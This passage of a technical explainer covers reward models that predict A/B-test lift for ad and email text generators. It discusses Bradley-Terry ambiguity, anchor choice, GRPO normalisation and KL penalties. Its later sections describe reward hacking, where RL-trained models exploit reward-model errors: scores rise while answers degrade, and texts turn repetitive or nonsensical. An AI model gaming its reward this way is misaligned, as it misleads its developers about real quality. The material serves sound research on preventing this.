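| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
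| Plus predicted conversion | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Plus diversity | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Final system, with some penalties applied to individual words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled the predicted conversion rate, but the texts became repetitive and less accurate or relevant. The final system fixed these problems but kept only about a quarter of the predicted gain. Baidu didn't test the high-scoring version on real users, so nobody knows how much of the rest was real.

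In live traffic, the final system raised conversions per showing by 9.19% over an older production model. The same base language model, fine-tuned on selected ads but without reinforcement learning, raised them by 5.25%. Reinforcement learning therefore added about 3.7% over fine-tuning alone. The share of texts that passed Baidu's compliance checks rose from 82.7% to 94.0%.

| Company | What the performance reward predicts | Alternative in the live test | Gain |
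|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | which text gets more clicks | model that imitates rewritten ads | 6.7% more clicks per showing |
| ByteDance | which video gets more clicks | same system before DPO and GRPO | 5.4% more conversions per showing |
| Nextdoor | whether a line would win on clicks | the post's own words | 1% more sessions |
| Baidu | a text's own conversion rate | fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning | 3.7% more conversions per showing |

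ByteDance's larger gain in conversions is not evidence for relative rewards, because the two companies differ in their audiences, ad formats and starting models. Both also combined the performance reward with other rewards.

None of the four companies reports a live test that isolates the choice between relative and absolute rewards. In such a test, a company would use the same records to train two reward models, one on click rates and the other on differences between click rates. It would then use each reward model to train a copy of the same generator, with the same algorithm and the same additional penalties, and compare the two generators live on the same audience.

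Such tests may be lacking partly because they would have to be so large. Judging by the precision of Meta's experiment, which had 34,849 advertisers, a test would need about 620,000 advertisers to detect, by the usual standard, that one reward raised the click rate by 2% more than the other. ByteDance's reserved traffic would suit such a test better. Randomly showing viewers videos from either generator for the same product would cancel differences between products and advertisers, which cause much of the noise when a company randomises advertisers.

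## What can a lift predictor not tell you?

Even if a lift predictor correctly predicted the winner of every A/B test, its predictions wouldn't show whether the winner was good. It is trained only on comparisons between versions in the same context, which don't determine how well any version does by itself. The size of a lift also depends on the unit, the control and who took part in the test.

### Why the level cannot be recovered

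In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, adding 3 to both scores on page B left the training loss unchanged. The same holds for every loss that depends only on score differences within a context. If s(x, y) is the score of output y in context x and g is any function of the context, then for a variant v and a control c

(s(x, v) + g(x)) − (s(x, c) + g(x)) = s(x, v) − s(x, c).

Here are three sets of scores for the two example pages, in percentage points:

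| | Page A, control | Page A, variant | Page B, control | Page B, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True conversion rates | 1.0 | 1.5 | 10 | 11 |
| Scores with both controls at zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Scores with arbitrary constants | 20 | 20.5 | 3 | 4 |

The lifts are 0.5 and 1 in every row, so a model trained on differences could learn the scores in any row. In the last row, both texts on page A score far above both texts on page B, although page B converts about ten times as well.

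*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, equivalent reward functions give the same probability for every preference, which the paper describes as a well-known problem with this family of models. A generator trained with DPO implies a reward for each text:

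implied reward = β × log(probability under the trained generator / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

To get a number, developers leave out the last term. The remaining score has a definite zero because the generator's probabilities must sum to one, but that zero has nothing to do with customers. Suppose β is 1, the starting model writes the control and the variant equally often on each page, and training reproduces the win probabilities of 84% and 77%. The control and variant then score about −1.16 and +0.52 on page A, and −0.76 and +0.43 on page B. These scores don't reflect page B's much higher conversion rate.

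*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether this kind of ambiguity matters. A given kind of data is sufficient for a task if all the reward functions that would fit an unlimited amount of it lead to the same answer. Comparisons within pages are sufficient for choosing a text on page A, because all three rows of the table favour the variant. They are not sufficient for ranking pages by conversion rate, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

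Comparisons across contexts would leave only one undetermined constant, shared by all contexts. Skalse and colleagues prove a result of this kind for noisy comparisons between sequences of actions that can begin in different situations. Their result depends on the noise, because if the judge errs more often when two options are close, we can infer the size of the gap from the error rate. If the judge never erred, we could infer only which option is better.

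Win-loss labels from very large A/B tests have a similar limit, because the better version almost always wins. Developers can still see the size of the gap if they kept the measured rates.

### Decisions that need a level

Suppose a click on a retailer's email is worth €2 and sending an email costs €0.01, mainly because some recipients unsubscribe. An email then pays for itself if more than 0.5% of recipients click. In one campaign, two versions of an email get click rates of 0.2% and 0.3%. In another, they get 2.0% and 2.1%. The lift is 0.1 percentage points in both campaigns, so a perfect lift predictor would favor the second version both times, even though the retailer would do better to send nothing in the first campaign, where both click rates are below 0.5%.

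Chatbot developers have the same difficulty when they want to reject poor answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry scores give them no threshold they can trust. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives two uses that need more than the raw score: routing (deciding which system should handle a request) and safety gating (blocking an output that isn't safe enough). Both need an extra calibration step that converts scores into probabilities. That step requires labels on an absolute scale, which a later section covers.

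Many reward models only need to put responses in the right order. But Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, require the order to be right for any two prompt-response pairs, including pairs with different prompts. Comparing responses to the same prompt can't guarantee that.

A company can also score the control alongside the new texts to see whether it should change anything. If the control scores higher than all five new texts, the company should keep it. The unknown constant doesn't change this ranking because it affects all six scores equally. Nextdoor's email system compared the post's own words with ChatGPT's line in this way. The control provides only a relative standard, though. On the retailer's first campaign, such a system could correctly rank the new email above the old one even though the retailer would lose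 money on both.

Scoring the control also makes it possible to compare contexts, if the model predicts lift in real units. Forecasts of +0.5 points on page A and +1 on page B can be compared whatever the constants are. But these forecasts cover only texts that already exist. A company deciding where to put its writers next month wants to know which pages have room for improvement. If page A converts 1% of visitors and most similar pages convert 5%, that is a good reason to work on page A, but the company can see this only from the absolute conversion rates.

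### Percentages or points

Page A's variant has the higher percentage lift, but page B's has the higher lift in points. If both pages get equal traffic, a company that can change only one should go by points and change page B, where the variant brings twice as many extra sales. Page A would be the better choice if it had more than twice as many visitors or earned more than twice as much per sale.

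On a single page with a single control, the choice of unit hardly matters, because lift in points, percentage lift and log ratio all put the candidates in the same order. Across pages, the unit should follow from the decision:

| Decision | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Which text to run on one page | points, percentage or log ratio |
| Whether the evidence for a new text is strong enough to switch | win probability, together with the size of the lift |
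| Which page to change first | visitors × lift in points × profit per sale |
| Whether a style of writing may work on a page with a different conversion rate | percentage lift or log ratio |
| Whether to send or publish anything | absolute rate, value per click or sale, and cost |

Percentages suit the fourth decision because good wording often multiplies a rate instead of adding a fixed amount to it. But forecasting sales still requires the new page's own rate and traffic.

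Averaging percentage lifts over pages can make a style look beneficial when it reduces total sales. Suppose a company tries urgent wording on both pages, and conversions rise by 50% on page A and fall by 10% on page B. The average percentage lift is +20%, and the average log ratio is also positive. But with 100,000 visitors per page, the company gains 500 sales on page A and loses 1,000 on page B, so total sales fall by 4.5%, even though both lifts were measured accurately.

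### When the control changes

Companies usually replace the control when a variant beats it. On page B, the control converted 10% and the variant 11%, so the variant became the new control. A third text then converted 11.55%. Its lift is +15.5% over the original control and +5% over the current one. Both figures are correct, but a training set that pools tests from both periods could contain the same text on the same page with two different labels.

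A regression model that reads only the new text cannot reconcile the two labels. If they are equally common, the model minimises its squared error by predicting +10.25%, which is wrong for either control. It can also learn to rank a worse text above a better one. A text that converts 10.8% gets a label of +8% if the company tested it against the original control, while the text that converts 11.55% gets only +5% if the company tested it against the stronger control.

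Training therefore has to account for which control each text faced. Developers can add the control's wording or conversion rate to the input, but a tag such as "current version" doesn't help, because it refers to different texts at different times. They can also score both texts with the same function and train on the difference between the scores. With log ratios as the target, scores of 0, 0.095 and 0.144 for the three texts fit every comparison among them.

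Percentage lifts from successive tests multiply:

1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155.

Adding lifts of 10% and 5% gives 15% instead of the correct 15.5%. The error is small here but grows with the number of tests. Ten wins of 5% each give a total gain of 63% when multiplied, but only 50% when added. Lifts in points can be added (1 + 0.55 = 1.55), and so can log ratios. In practice, the multiplied figure is often too high because companies promote the variants that did best in their tests, partly through luck. If each of those ten variants was actually only 3% better than the one before, the true gain is 34%.

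Replacing the control also makes it hard to track a generator over time. A generator whose texts always convert at 11.55% has a lift of 15.5% in the first period, 5% in the second and zero once the company adopts one of its texts as the control. To measure the generator's progress, the company has to keep showing an old control to some visitors or record the control's conversion rate in each test.

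### Choosing a reference for all candidates

Chatbot benchmarks often compare every model with one fixed reference, known as an anchor, because comparing all models with each other takes many more judgements. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They had AI judges compare the answers of every pair of 22 language models on each of 750 prompts. This let them rank the models by their results against each possible anchor and check these rankings against the one from all pairs.

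With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B. Ranking models by their results against it put about 98% of model pairs in the same order as the full set of comparisons. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set, at about 91%. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used human votes as the standard, o3 was again the worst, with about 66% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79% for the best anchor, Qwen3 32B. The case against weak anchors is less clear, because the low-ranked Llama 4 Maverick was the second-worst anchor when measured against the judge's full ranking but only slightly below average when measured against the human ranking.

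A strong model makes a poor anchor because it wins nearly all the time. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about which of the others was better. On average, two models got different verdicts on only 45% of prompts when compared with o3, versus 61% when compared with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a small difference between two models (a 55:45 split of the prompts where their verdicts differ) would take 1,372 prompts with o3 as the anchor and 1,012 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark has.

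The Bradley-Terry formula also implies that two texts are harder to tell apart when the reference is much better than both. Take two texts with scores of 1.0 and 1.5. Against a reference with a score of 1.25, they win 44% and 56% of comparisons. Against a reference with a score of 5, they win 1.8% and 2.9%, and it takes about 11 times as many comparisons to tell them apart with the same confidence. Similarly, for training, Sun and colleagues give a bound on the error in a score gap that grows as the win probability approaches 0 or 1, so they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality.

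This problem comes from win-loss labels, not from lift in general. If an A/B test measures click rates of 3.0% and 3.2% for two variants, their lifts differ by 0.2 percentage points whether the control gets 1% or 6%. But if the developers record only whether each variant beat the control, both variants lose to a control at 6% and get the same label. A company deciding whether to replace its control has to compare variants with that control. It can choose the reference freely only when it wants to rank many candidates, and then a text of middling quality works better.

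### Preferences that go in circles

Giving each text a single score also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. To fit the first two preferences, the scores must satisfy s(A) > s(B) and s(B) > s(C), which implies s(A) > s(C). If C usually beats A, no set of scores can fit all three results.

Such cycles can arise even when every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of readers rank three taglines A, B, C from best to worst, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds of readers then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the study of this kind of aggregation back at least to Condorcet's work on majority preferences. A Bradley-Terry model gives the three taglines equal scores and predicts an even split for each pair, although readers split two to one on every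 pair. The choice of reference determines which tagline looks best. A looks best if the reference is B, B if it is C, and C if it is A.

Click rates can't form a cycle in this way. In an A/B test, each visitor sees one version and each version has its own click rate, so the versions can always be ranked. Tests run at different times can still appear to form a cycle. If B beats A in January, C beats B in March and A beats C in June, the audience may have changed or one of the results may be luck. Cycles are therefore a more serious problem for reward models that learn from judges than for those that learn from clicks.

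In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often an AI judge's three verdicts on a group of three chatbots were not transitive. Across four such groups, this happened on 4% to 8% of prompts for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Much of this came from position bias. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order of the answers affected at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. But GPT-4-Turbo also contradicted itself on some prompts where the order made no difference.

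The contradictions mostly averaged out over many prompts. Among 20 chatbots, Xu and colleagues found no case in which A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A. The win rates had smaller inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts the same 68% for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

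Rankings nevertheless depended heavily on the reference model. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 chatbots 20 times, using each one as the reference in turn. Only 20% of the chatbots had the same rank every time, and on average 61% had the same rank in any two rankings. Part of this instability would occur even with a perfectly transitive judge, because the benchmark has 805 prompts and chance can shift a win rate by a point or two, which is enough to swap closely matched chatbots. Comparing all the chatbots with each other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.821 to 0.863.

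More recent evidence suggests that true cycles are rare. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small language models compare 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality. They showed each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the verdict changed. None of the six judges produced a measurable share of cycles. In nearly all the violations of transitivity, the judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C. A single score can represent that pattern. For example, a judge would give these verdicts if the three texts scored 2, 1 and 0 and it couldn't detect gaps smaller than 1.5.

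Transitivity violations were also a poor guide to how well a judge ranked the texts. Gemma 3 4B violated transitivity in 27% of triples on the readability task and GPT-5.4 nano in about 11%, yet their rankings correlated similarly with the teachers' ranking (0.676 and 0.691). Consistency on pairs that humans had placed far apart did predict a good ranking. Brocai and Becker had only 12 combinations of judge and task, so they could have missed a moderate relationship between transitivity and ranking accuracy.

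Their result is reassuring for ranking texts that vary widely in quality, but less so for choosing among five headlines from the same generator, which may all be close in quality. As Brocai and Becker note, close pairs matter more when the candidates are similar, and judges are least consistent on those pairs.

### Averages over different people

An average lift can hide opposite effects on different groups. Suppose half the visitors to page A are new and half are returning, and 1.0% of each group buy with the control. With the variant, 2.2% of new visitors buy and 0.8% of returning visitors do. The overall rate is 1.5%, so the lift is +0.5 points, the same as if the variant had raised each group's rate by 0.5 points. A company that recorded the two groups separately could show the variant only to new visitors and raise the overall rate to 1.6%.

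The average also stops being correct when the audience changes. If the share of new visitors falls to 10%, the same variant converts 0.94% of visitors and loses to the control. The variant breaks even when one visitor in seven is new. A lift predictor trained on overall results would still predict that the variant wins, because neither text has changed. Advertising to a new audience or sending an email to a different list can cause this shift.

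Opposite effects can also cancel completely. If a variant gains 1 point among new visitors and loses 1 point among an equal number of returning visitors, its average lift is zero, the same as a variant that only moves a comma. The company would lose nothing by ignoring the comma change, but it could benefit from the first variant by showing it only to new visitors. If nobody recorded which visitors were new, the company can't distinguish the two cases from the overall rates.

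Such differences between judges count as noise under the assumptions that Sun and colleagues list for the Bradley-Terry model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes a model that predicts a probability for each possible quality rating instead of a single score. The predicted distribution can have two peaks when some annotators love a response and others dislike it.

A text can win most of the judges' votes against the baseline and still have negative average lift. Suppose 60% of customers like a new text slightly more and become 0.1 points more likely to buy, while the other 40% dislike it and become 1 point less likely to buy. If these customers voted, the new text would win 60 to 40. But its average lift would be 0.06 − 0.40 = −0.34 points, because lift takes into account how much each customer's likelihood of buying changes, and a vote doesn't.

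## What changes when a model is trained to maximise predicted lift?

If reward models were perfectly accurate, training a generator on lift in percentage points would lead to the same policy as training it on absolute rates, because subtracting the control's rate doesn't affect which texts are best or how strongly training should favour them. The same isn't true of dividing by that rate, or of other common ways of rescaling the reward. Real reward models make errors, so a generator that maximises predicted lift ends up favouring texts whose lift the model overestimates.

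### Subtracting a baseline

When the policy π writes a text y for a context x, the simplest reinforcement-learning update is proportional to

(r(x, y) − b(x)) × ∇ log π(y | x).

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes y more likely. Averaged over all the texts the policy might write, the baseline's part of this update is, apart from its sign,

Σ π(y | x) b(x) ∇ log π(y | x) = b(x) Σ ∇π(y | x) = b(x) ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0.

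The last steps work because the probabilities always sum to one. The baseline can come out of the sum because it is the same for every text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) gives this proof for language models, where the context also includes the words written so far.

Suppose the policy writes page A's control (1.0%) and variant (1.5%) equally often, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of writing the variant. Then ∇ log π is +0.5 for the variant and −0.5 for the control.

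| Baseline | Update after the variant | Update after the control | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.75 | −0.50 | +0.125 |
| 1.0, the control's rate | +0.25 | 0 | +0.125 |
| 1.25, the average of the two | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 |

The average is the same in every row, but the individual updates vary less with a good baseline, so training needs fewer samples.

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model π₀. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the texts the policy writes. For each context, training then maximises

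average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

To find the optimum, define

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are identical, so π* is the best policy. Subtracting b(x) from every reward multiplies every exponential and Z(x) by exp(−b(x)/β), so the factor cancels and π* stays the same.

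The arbitrary constants in a lift predictor's scores are harmless when a model is trained to maximise predicted lift. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) tested subtraction on its own and found no change in performance.

### Dividing by the control's rate

Percentage lift is r/b − 1, where b is now the control's rate. With this as the reward, the optimum is proportional to

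π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/(βb)).

Dividing by the baseline still affects the result, although subtracting 1 doesn't. Measured in percentage points, the penalty's coefficient is effectively βb instead of β, so the penalty is ten times as strong on page B, where the control converts 10%, as on page A, where it converts 1%.

For example, suppose a new text adds half a point on each page, and the starting model writes the new text and the control equally often. If β is 0.25 and the reward is lift in points, the exponent is 0.5/0.25 = 2 on both pages, and the trained policy writes the new text 88% of the time. If the reward is percentage lift, it is 0.5 on page A but 0.05 on page B. The exponent on page B falls to 0.2, and the policy writes the new text there 55% of the time.

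If 1% of visitors buy on page A and 10% buy on page B, and traffic is equal, a gain of half a percentage point brings the same number of extra sales on both pages. Percentage lift therefore favours page A more than sales justify. But if good wording raises any rate by a tenth, it adds 0.1 points on page A and 1 point on page B. The reward for good wording, measured as lift in points, is then ten times as large on page B, and a generator that has to learn one style for both pages learns mainly from page B.

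Likewise, noise in the control's measured rate affects training only if developers divide by that rate. If noise lowers page A's measured control rate from 1.0% to 0.8%, dividing by it makes every difference between texts on that page 25% larger.

The log ratio avoids this problem. Since log(r/b) = log r − log b, the control's rate b only subtracts a constant from the reward, and the optimum is proportional to π₀ × r^(1/β). The logarithm still gives more weight to gains on pages with low rates.

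### Group-relative training

GRPO, which ByteDance and Baidu used for their ads, subtracts the group's mean reward from each text's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training favours the text. Suppose the rewards are lifts, and three texts on one page have rewards of −3.0, −3.1 and −3.2, while three on another have 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0. In both groups the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so training reinforces the best text in the first group as strongly as the best text in the second, even though every text in the first group is worse than the control.

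An absolute reward wouldn't prevent this, because GRPO would subtract the group's mean from it too. This behaviour isn't a mistake if the policy has to write something, since it should then favour the least bad text. The policy can learn to leave a page alone only if keeping the control is one of its possible outputs. That option would have a lift of zero, well above every other option in the first group.

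The group's mean isn't a pure context baseline, because it includes the text's own reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that this makes little difference. Subtracting the mean of all three rewards gives two thirds of the result of subtracting the mean of the other two, and this constant factor only changes the size of the steps.

Dividing by the standard deviation is more controversial. Three texts with click rates of 1.00%, 1.01% and 1.02% get the same advantages as three with rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, so GRPO discards the size of the predicted lift. If the reward model can't reliably detect a difference of 0.01 percentage points, the policy learns as strongly from the reward model's errors as from real differences. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the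 difference. The division also cancels any earlier division by the control's rate, so lift in percentage points and lift as a percentage of the control's rate give identical updates, unless developers add other rewards to the lift first.

Liu and colleagues criticise dividing by the standard deviation because it gives questions unequal weight. In maths training, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the standard deviation is 0.50 when four of eight answers are right and 0.33 when only one is. The same difference in reward therefore counts 1.5 times as much on the harder question. With large groups, GRPO effectively maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p, so an increase from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) extends the arcsine result to groups of any size.

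GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so long wrong answers get a smaller penalty per word than short ones. Liu and colleagues removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, and named the result Dr. GRPO. When they used it to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, the model's wrong answers were much shorter than with GRPO, and its reasoning performance didn't drop. Because they removed both divisions together, the experiment doesn't isolate the harm from dividing by the standard deviation.

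### Tasks with several steps

The proofs about subtracting a baseline assume that the policy can't influence which context comes next. But the policy does influence it in a sales conversation or a series of emails, because each message affects what the customer does. Adding a constant to every score in one situation then rewards the policy for getting into that situation.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied a common form of this error. They assume that people who compare two short sequences of actions judge how good the decisions were, not how much reward the actions collected. A model trained on such comparisons learns each action's advantage, which here means its value minus the value of the best action in the same situation. The best action has an advantage of zero, and worse actions have negative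 advantages. Developers who mistake these advantages for rewards train a policy to maximise their sum.

Maximising predicted lift does no harm if the model has learned the advantages exactly, because no sequence of actions can total more than zero, and taking the best action every time achieves zero. But small errors can cause serious problems if the policy can return to the same situation. Suppose a sales assistant can either close a sale, with a true advantage of 0, or ask an unnecessary question first, with a true advantage of −0.1. Comparing the two actions determines only the gap between them, so the model might learn +0.2 for closing and +0.1 for asking. Closing immediately then earns 0.2 in total, but asking ten questions first earns 1.2, so the assistant learns to keep asking questions.

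Knox and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the action with the highest learned advantage at each step instead of adding the advantages up. In the example, the assistant would close the sale.

How people judge unfinished sequences is less clear. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they imagine how each sequence is likely to continue, which fits Knox and colleagues' assumption. *SP3O* (2026) objects that this would require judges to understand how the whole environment responds to each action. An A/B test doesn't depend on judges' understanding if the company waits for the final purchase, but the measured lift of one email still depends on the emails that followed it during the test.

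None of this affects a generator that writes one text per page. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) states that judging two sequences by their decisions gives the same preferences as judging them by their rewards if both start in the same situation, have predictable transitions and finish the task. Choosing a single headline meets all three conditions.

### Why the best prediction disappoints

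Suppose a generator writes 16 texts for a page. Their true lifts average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 points. The lift predictor's errors also average zero, are independent of the true lifts, and have a standard deviation of 4 points. The predicted lifts then have a standard deviation of

√(2² + 4²) = 4.47 points.

The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best text has a predicted lift of about +7.9 points. But true lift accounts for only a fifth of the variance of the predictions, so the expected true lift of that text is

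7.9 × 2² / (2² + 4²) = 1.6 points.

The other 6.3 points are prediction error. Choosing the text with the highest predicted lift favours texts that the predictor has overestimated, even though it doesn't overestimate texts in general.

| Texts to choose from | Predicted lift of the chosen text | Its true lift | True lift of the best text available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.6 | +0.9 | +2.1 |
| 16 | +7.9 | +1.6 | +3.5 |
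| 100 | +11.2 | +2.2 | +5.0 |
| 1,000 | +14.5 | +2.9 | +6.5 |

Going from 16 texts to 1,000 raises the predicted lift by 6.6 points and the true lift by only 1.3.

A company can correct the forecast by multiplying each predicted lift by a shrinkage factor, here 0.2. It can estimate the factor by fitting measured lift to predicted lift in past experiments, provided the tested texts resemble the new ones. If the factor is the same for every text, the ranking doesn't change, but a forecast of 7.9 points becomes a more realistic 1.6. The ranking can change if some predictions are more reliable than others. A predicted lift of +8 with an error of 4 points shrinks to +1.6, while one of +5 with an error of 2 points shrinks to +2.5, so the second text is the better choice.

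Reinforcement learning exploits prediction errors in the same proportion. If true lifts and errors are normally distributed across the starting model's texts, the optimum under a KL penalty raises the average predicted lift by 20/β and the average true lift by 4/β. Lowering β increases both, but the true gain remains a fifth of the predicted gain.

### When more optimisation makes the texts worse

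In the example above, choosing from more texts always helps a little, because the errors are normal and unrelated to true lift. Suppose instead that 1% of the generator's texts are nonsense made of words that used to win, with a predicted lift of +25 and a true lift of −10. The chance that at least one appears is 4% among four texts, 15% among 16 and 63% among 100. The expected true lift of the top-scoring text is then +0.5 with four texts, −0.1 with 16 and −5.5 with 100, even though its predicted lift keeps rising.

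A model trained to maximise predicted lift can still overoptimise its reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) showed in synthetic experiments that optimising a learned reward harder could lower the "gold" reward that stood in for true quality. Meta's developers saw a similar pattern when AdLlama's texts became repetitive. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because the same outputs still score highest, including any nonsense the reward model overrates.

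In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found the problem in several newer models. They trained chatbots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that uses a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the score kept rising for about a thousand steps while the answers got worse. Then the score collapsed, and a judge model no longer preferred any of its answers to the starting model's. A smaller Gemma model answered a request to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas with a long description of Caribbean beaches and resorts. Qwen3-4B showed no collapse, so the problem depends on the model as well as the reward.

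A KL penalty is the usual protection, since a learned reward is at best a proxy for what developers want, as the RLHF Book explains. When Fu and colleagues increased the penalty tenfold, the scores fell and the answers improved. But they cite a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that found the penalty can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. The nonsense texts in the example are errors of this kind.

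### Scoring against reference outputs

Some developers compare each output with reference outputs and limit the reward for beating them by a large margin. The table gives the reward in three such designs, where d is the output's score minus a reference score and σ is the logistic function.

| Design | Reward | Reward for a large win |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive reward (Shen and colleagues, 2024) | d | unlimited |
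| Log-sigmoid (Wang and colleagues, 2024) | log σ(d) | levels off at 0 |
| Sigmoid (Fu and colleagues, 2025) | σ(d) | levels off at 1 |

The contrastive reward only subtracts a baseline from the original reward, so in theory it leaves the optimum unchanged. Shen and colleagues still found an improvement over ordinary PPO. A separate reward model scored their chatbot's answers higher than PPO's on 52% to 74% of prompts, depending on the data set, and the gains were largest on prompts where the starting model had scored poorly. Less noise in training may explain some of the improvement. But they also multiplied the contrastive reward by a changing factor to keep it on the scale of the original reward. This alters its weight relative to the KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subtraction.

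Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid from a definition of success. They count an output as good if it would beat the reference, which under the Bradley-Terry model has a probability of σ(d). If the aim is to write what the starting model would write, but only when it is good, each text's probability should be proportional to

π₀(y | x) × σ(d).

With β at 1, this is the optimum when the reward is log σ(d).

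Suppose one text beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Training on raw Bradley-Terry scores multiplies the odds of generating the second text rather than the first by about 10, although few readers would notice a difference. Training on the log-sigmoid multiplies those odds by 1.01. With the log-sigmoid, fixing a text that loses therefore raises the reward much more than improving one that already wins.

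The log-sigmoid also changes how two rewards combine. Suppose one ad beats the reference 90% of the time on appeal and 90% on accuracy, and another wins 99% on appeal but only 45% on accuracy. Their raw scores add up to the same total, so the second ad's appeal fully compensates for its poor accuracy. Adding the log-sigmoids is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first ad and 0.45 for the second. These products are the chances of beating the reference on both counts if the two judgements are independent.

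In tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, the log-sigmoid outperformed the raw score at every distance from the starting model. It also reduced shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. The log-sigmoid needs a sensible reference, because adding a constant to d now changes the shape of the reward. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. With a reference of zero for all prompts, the log-sigmoid performed worse than the raw score.

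The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so a very bad text can still produce an extremely negative reward. Fu and colleagues therefore use the sigmoid itself, which is the predicted chance of beating the reference and always lies between 0 and 1. They trained Gemma 2 2B with several versions of the reward and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length.

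| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten. The KL penalty was weak in these runs, and a stronger one would probably have helped the raw score. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best version of the model during training. It mainly keeps quality high for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

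According to *AgenticGen*, ByteDance's rubric reward model also compares a candidate video with a reference video to determine whether the candidate is better. But ByteDance trains with GRPO, where the benefit of limiting large wins is less certain.

In the GRPO runs by Fu and colleagues, the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended at about 62% with the sigmoid. DPO reached 74%. With Qwen3-4B, the raw score did slightly better than the sigmoid (84% against 81%). They suggest that the sigmoid mainly stabilises the critic, which GRPO doesn't have.

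Dividing by the standard deviation may be another reason. Suppose three texts score 3, 4 and 5 points above the reference. The sigmoid turns these scores into 0.953, 0.982 and 0.993, which are almost equal, as intended. GRPO's division then spreads them out into advantages of −1.36, +0.35 and +1.01, nearly as far apart as the −1.22, 0 and +1.22 it would have computed from the raw scores. To keep the sigmoid's limit on large wins, developers would have to skip the division, as Dr. GRPO does.

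## How does predicted lift come apart from the business outcome?

A retailer that trains a generator on predicted lift in clicks usually wants profit, and the two are several steps apart:

predicted lift in clicks → true lift in clicks → lift in purchases → value over the following months and years.

The first step fails when the model mispredicts lift, and prediction error grows when a generator searches for the highest score, as the previous section showed. The later steps can fail even if the model predicts lift in clicks perfectly. Most of these failures would affect a reward model that predicts absolute click rates equally. A few are specific to lift, because subtracting the control's result can hide harm to the control or to the whole site.

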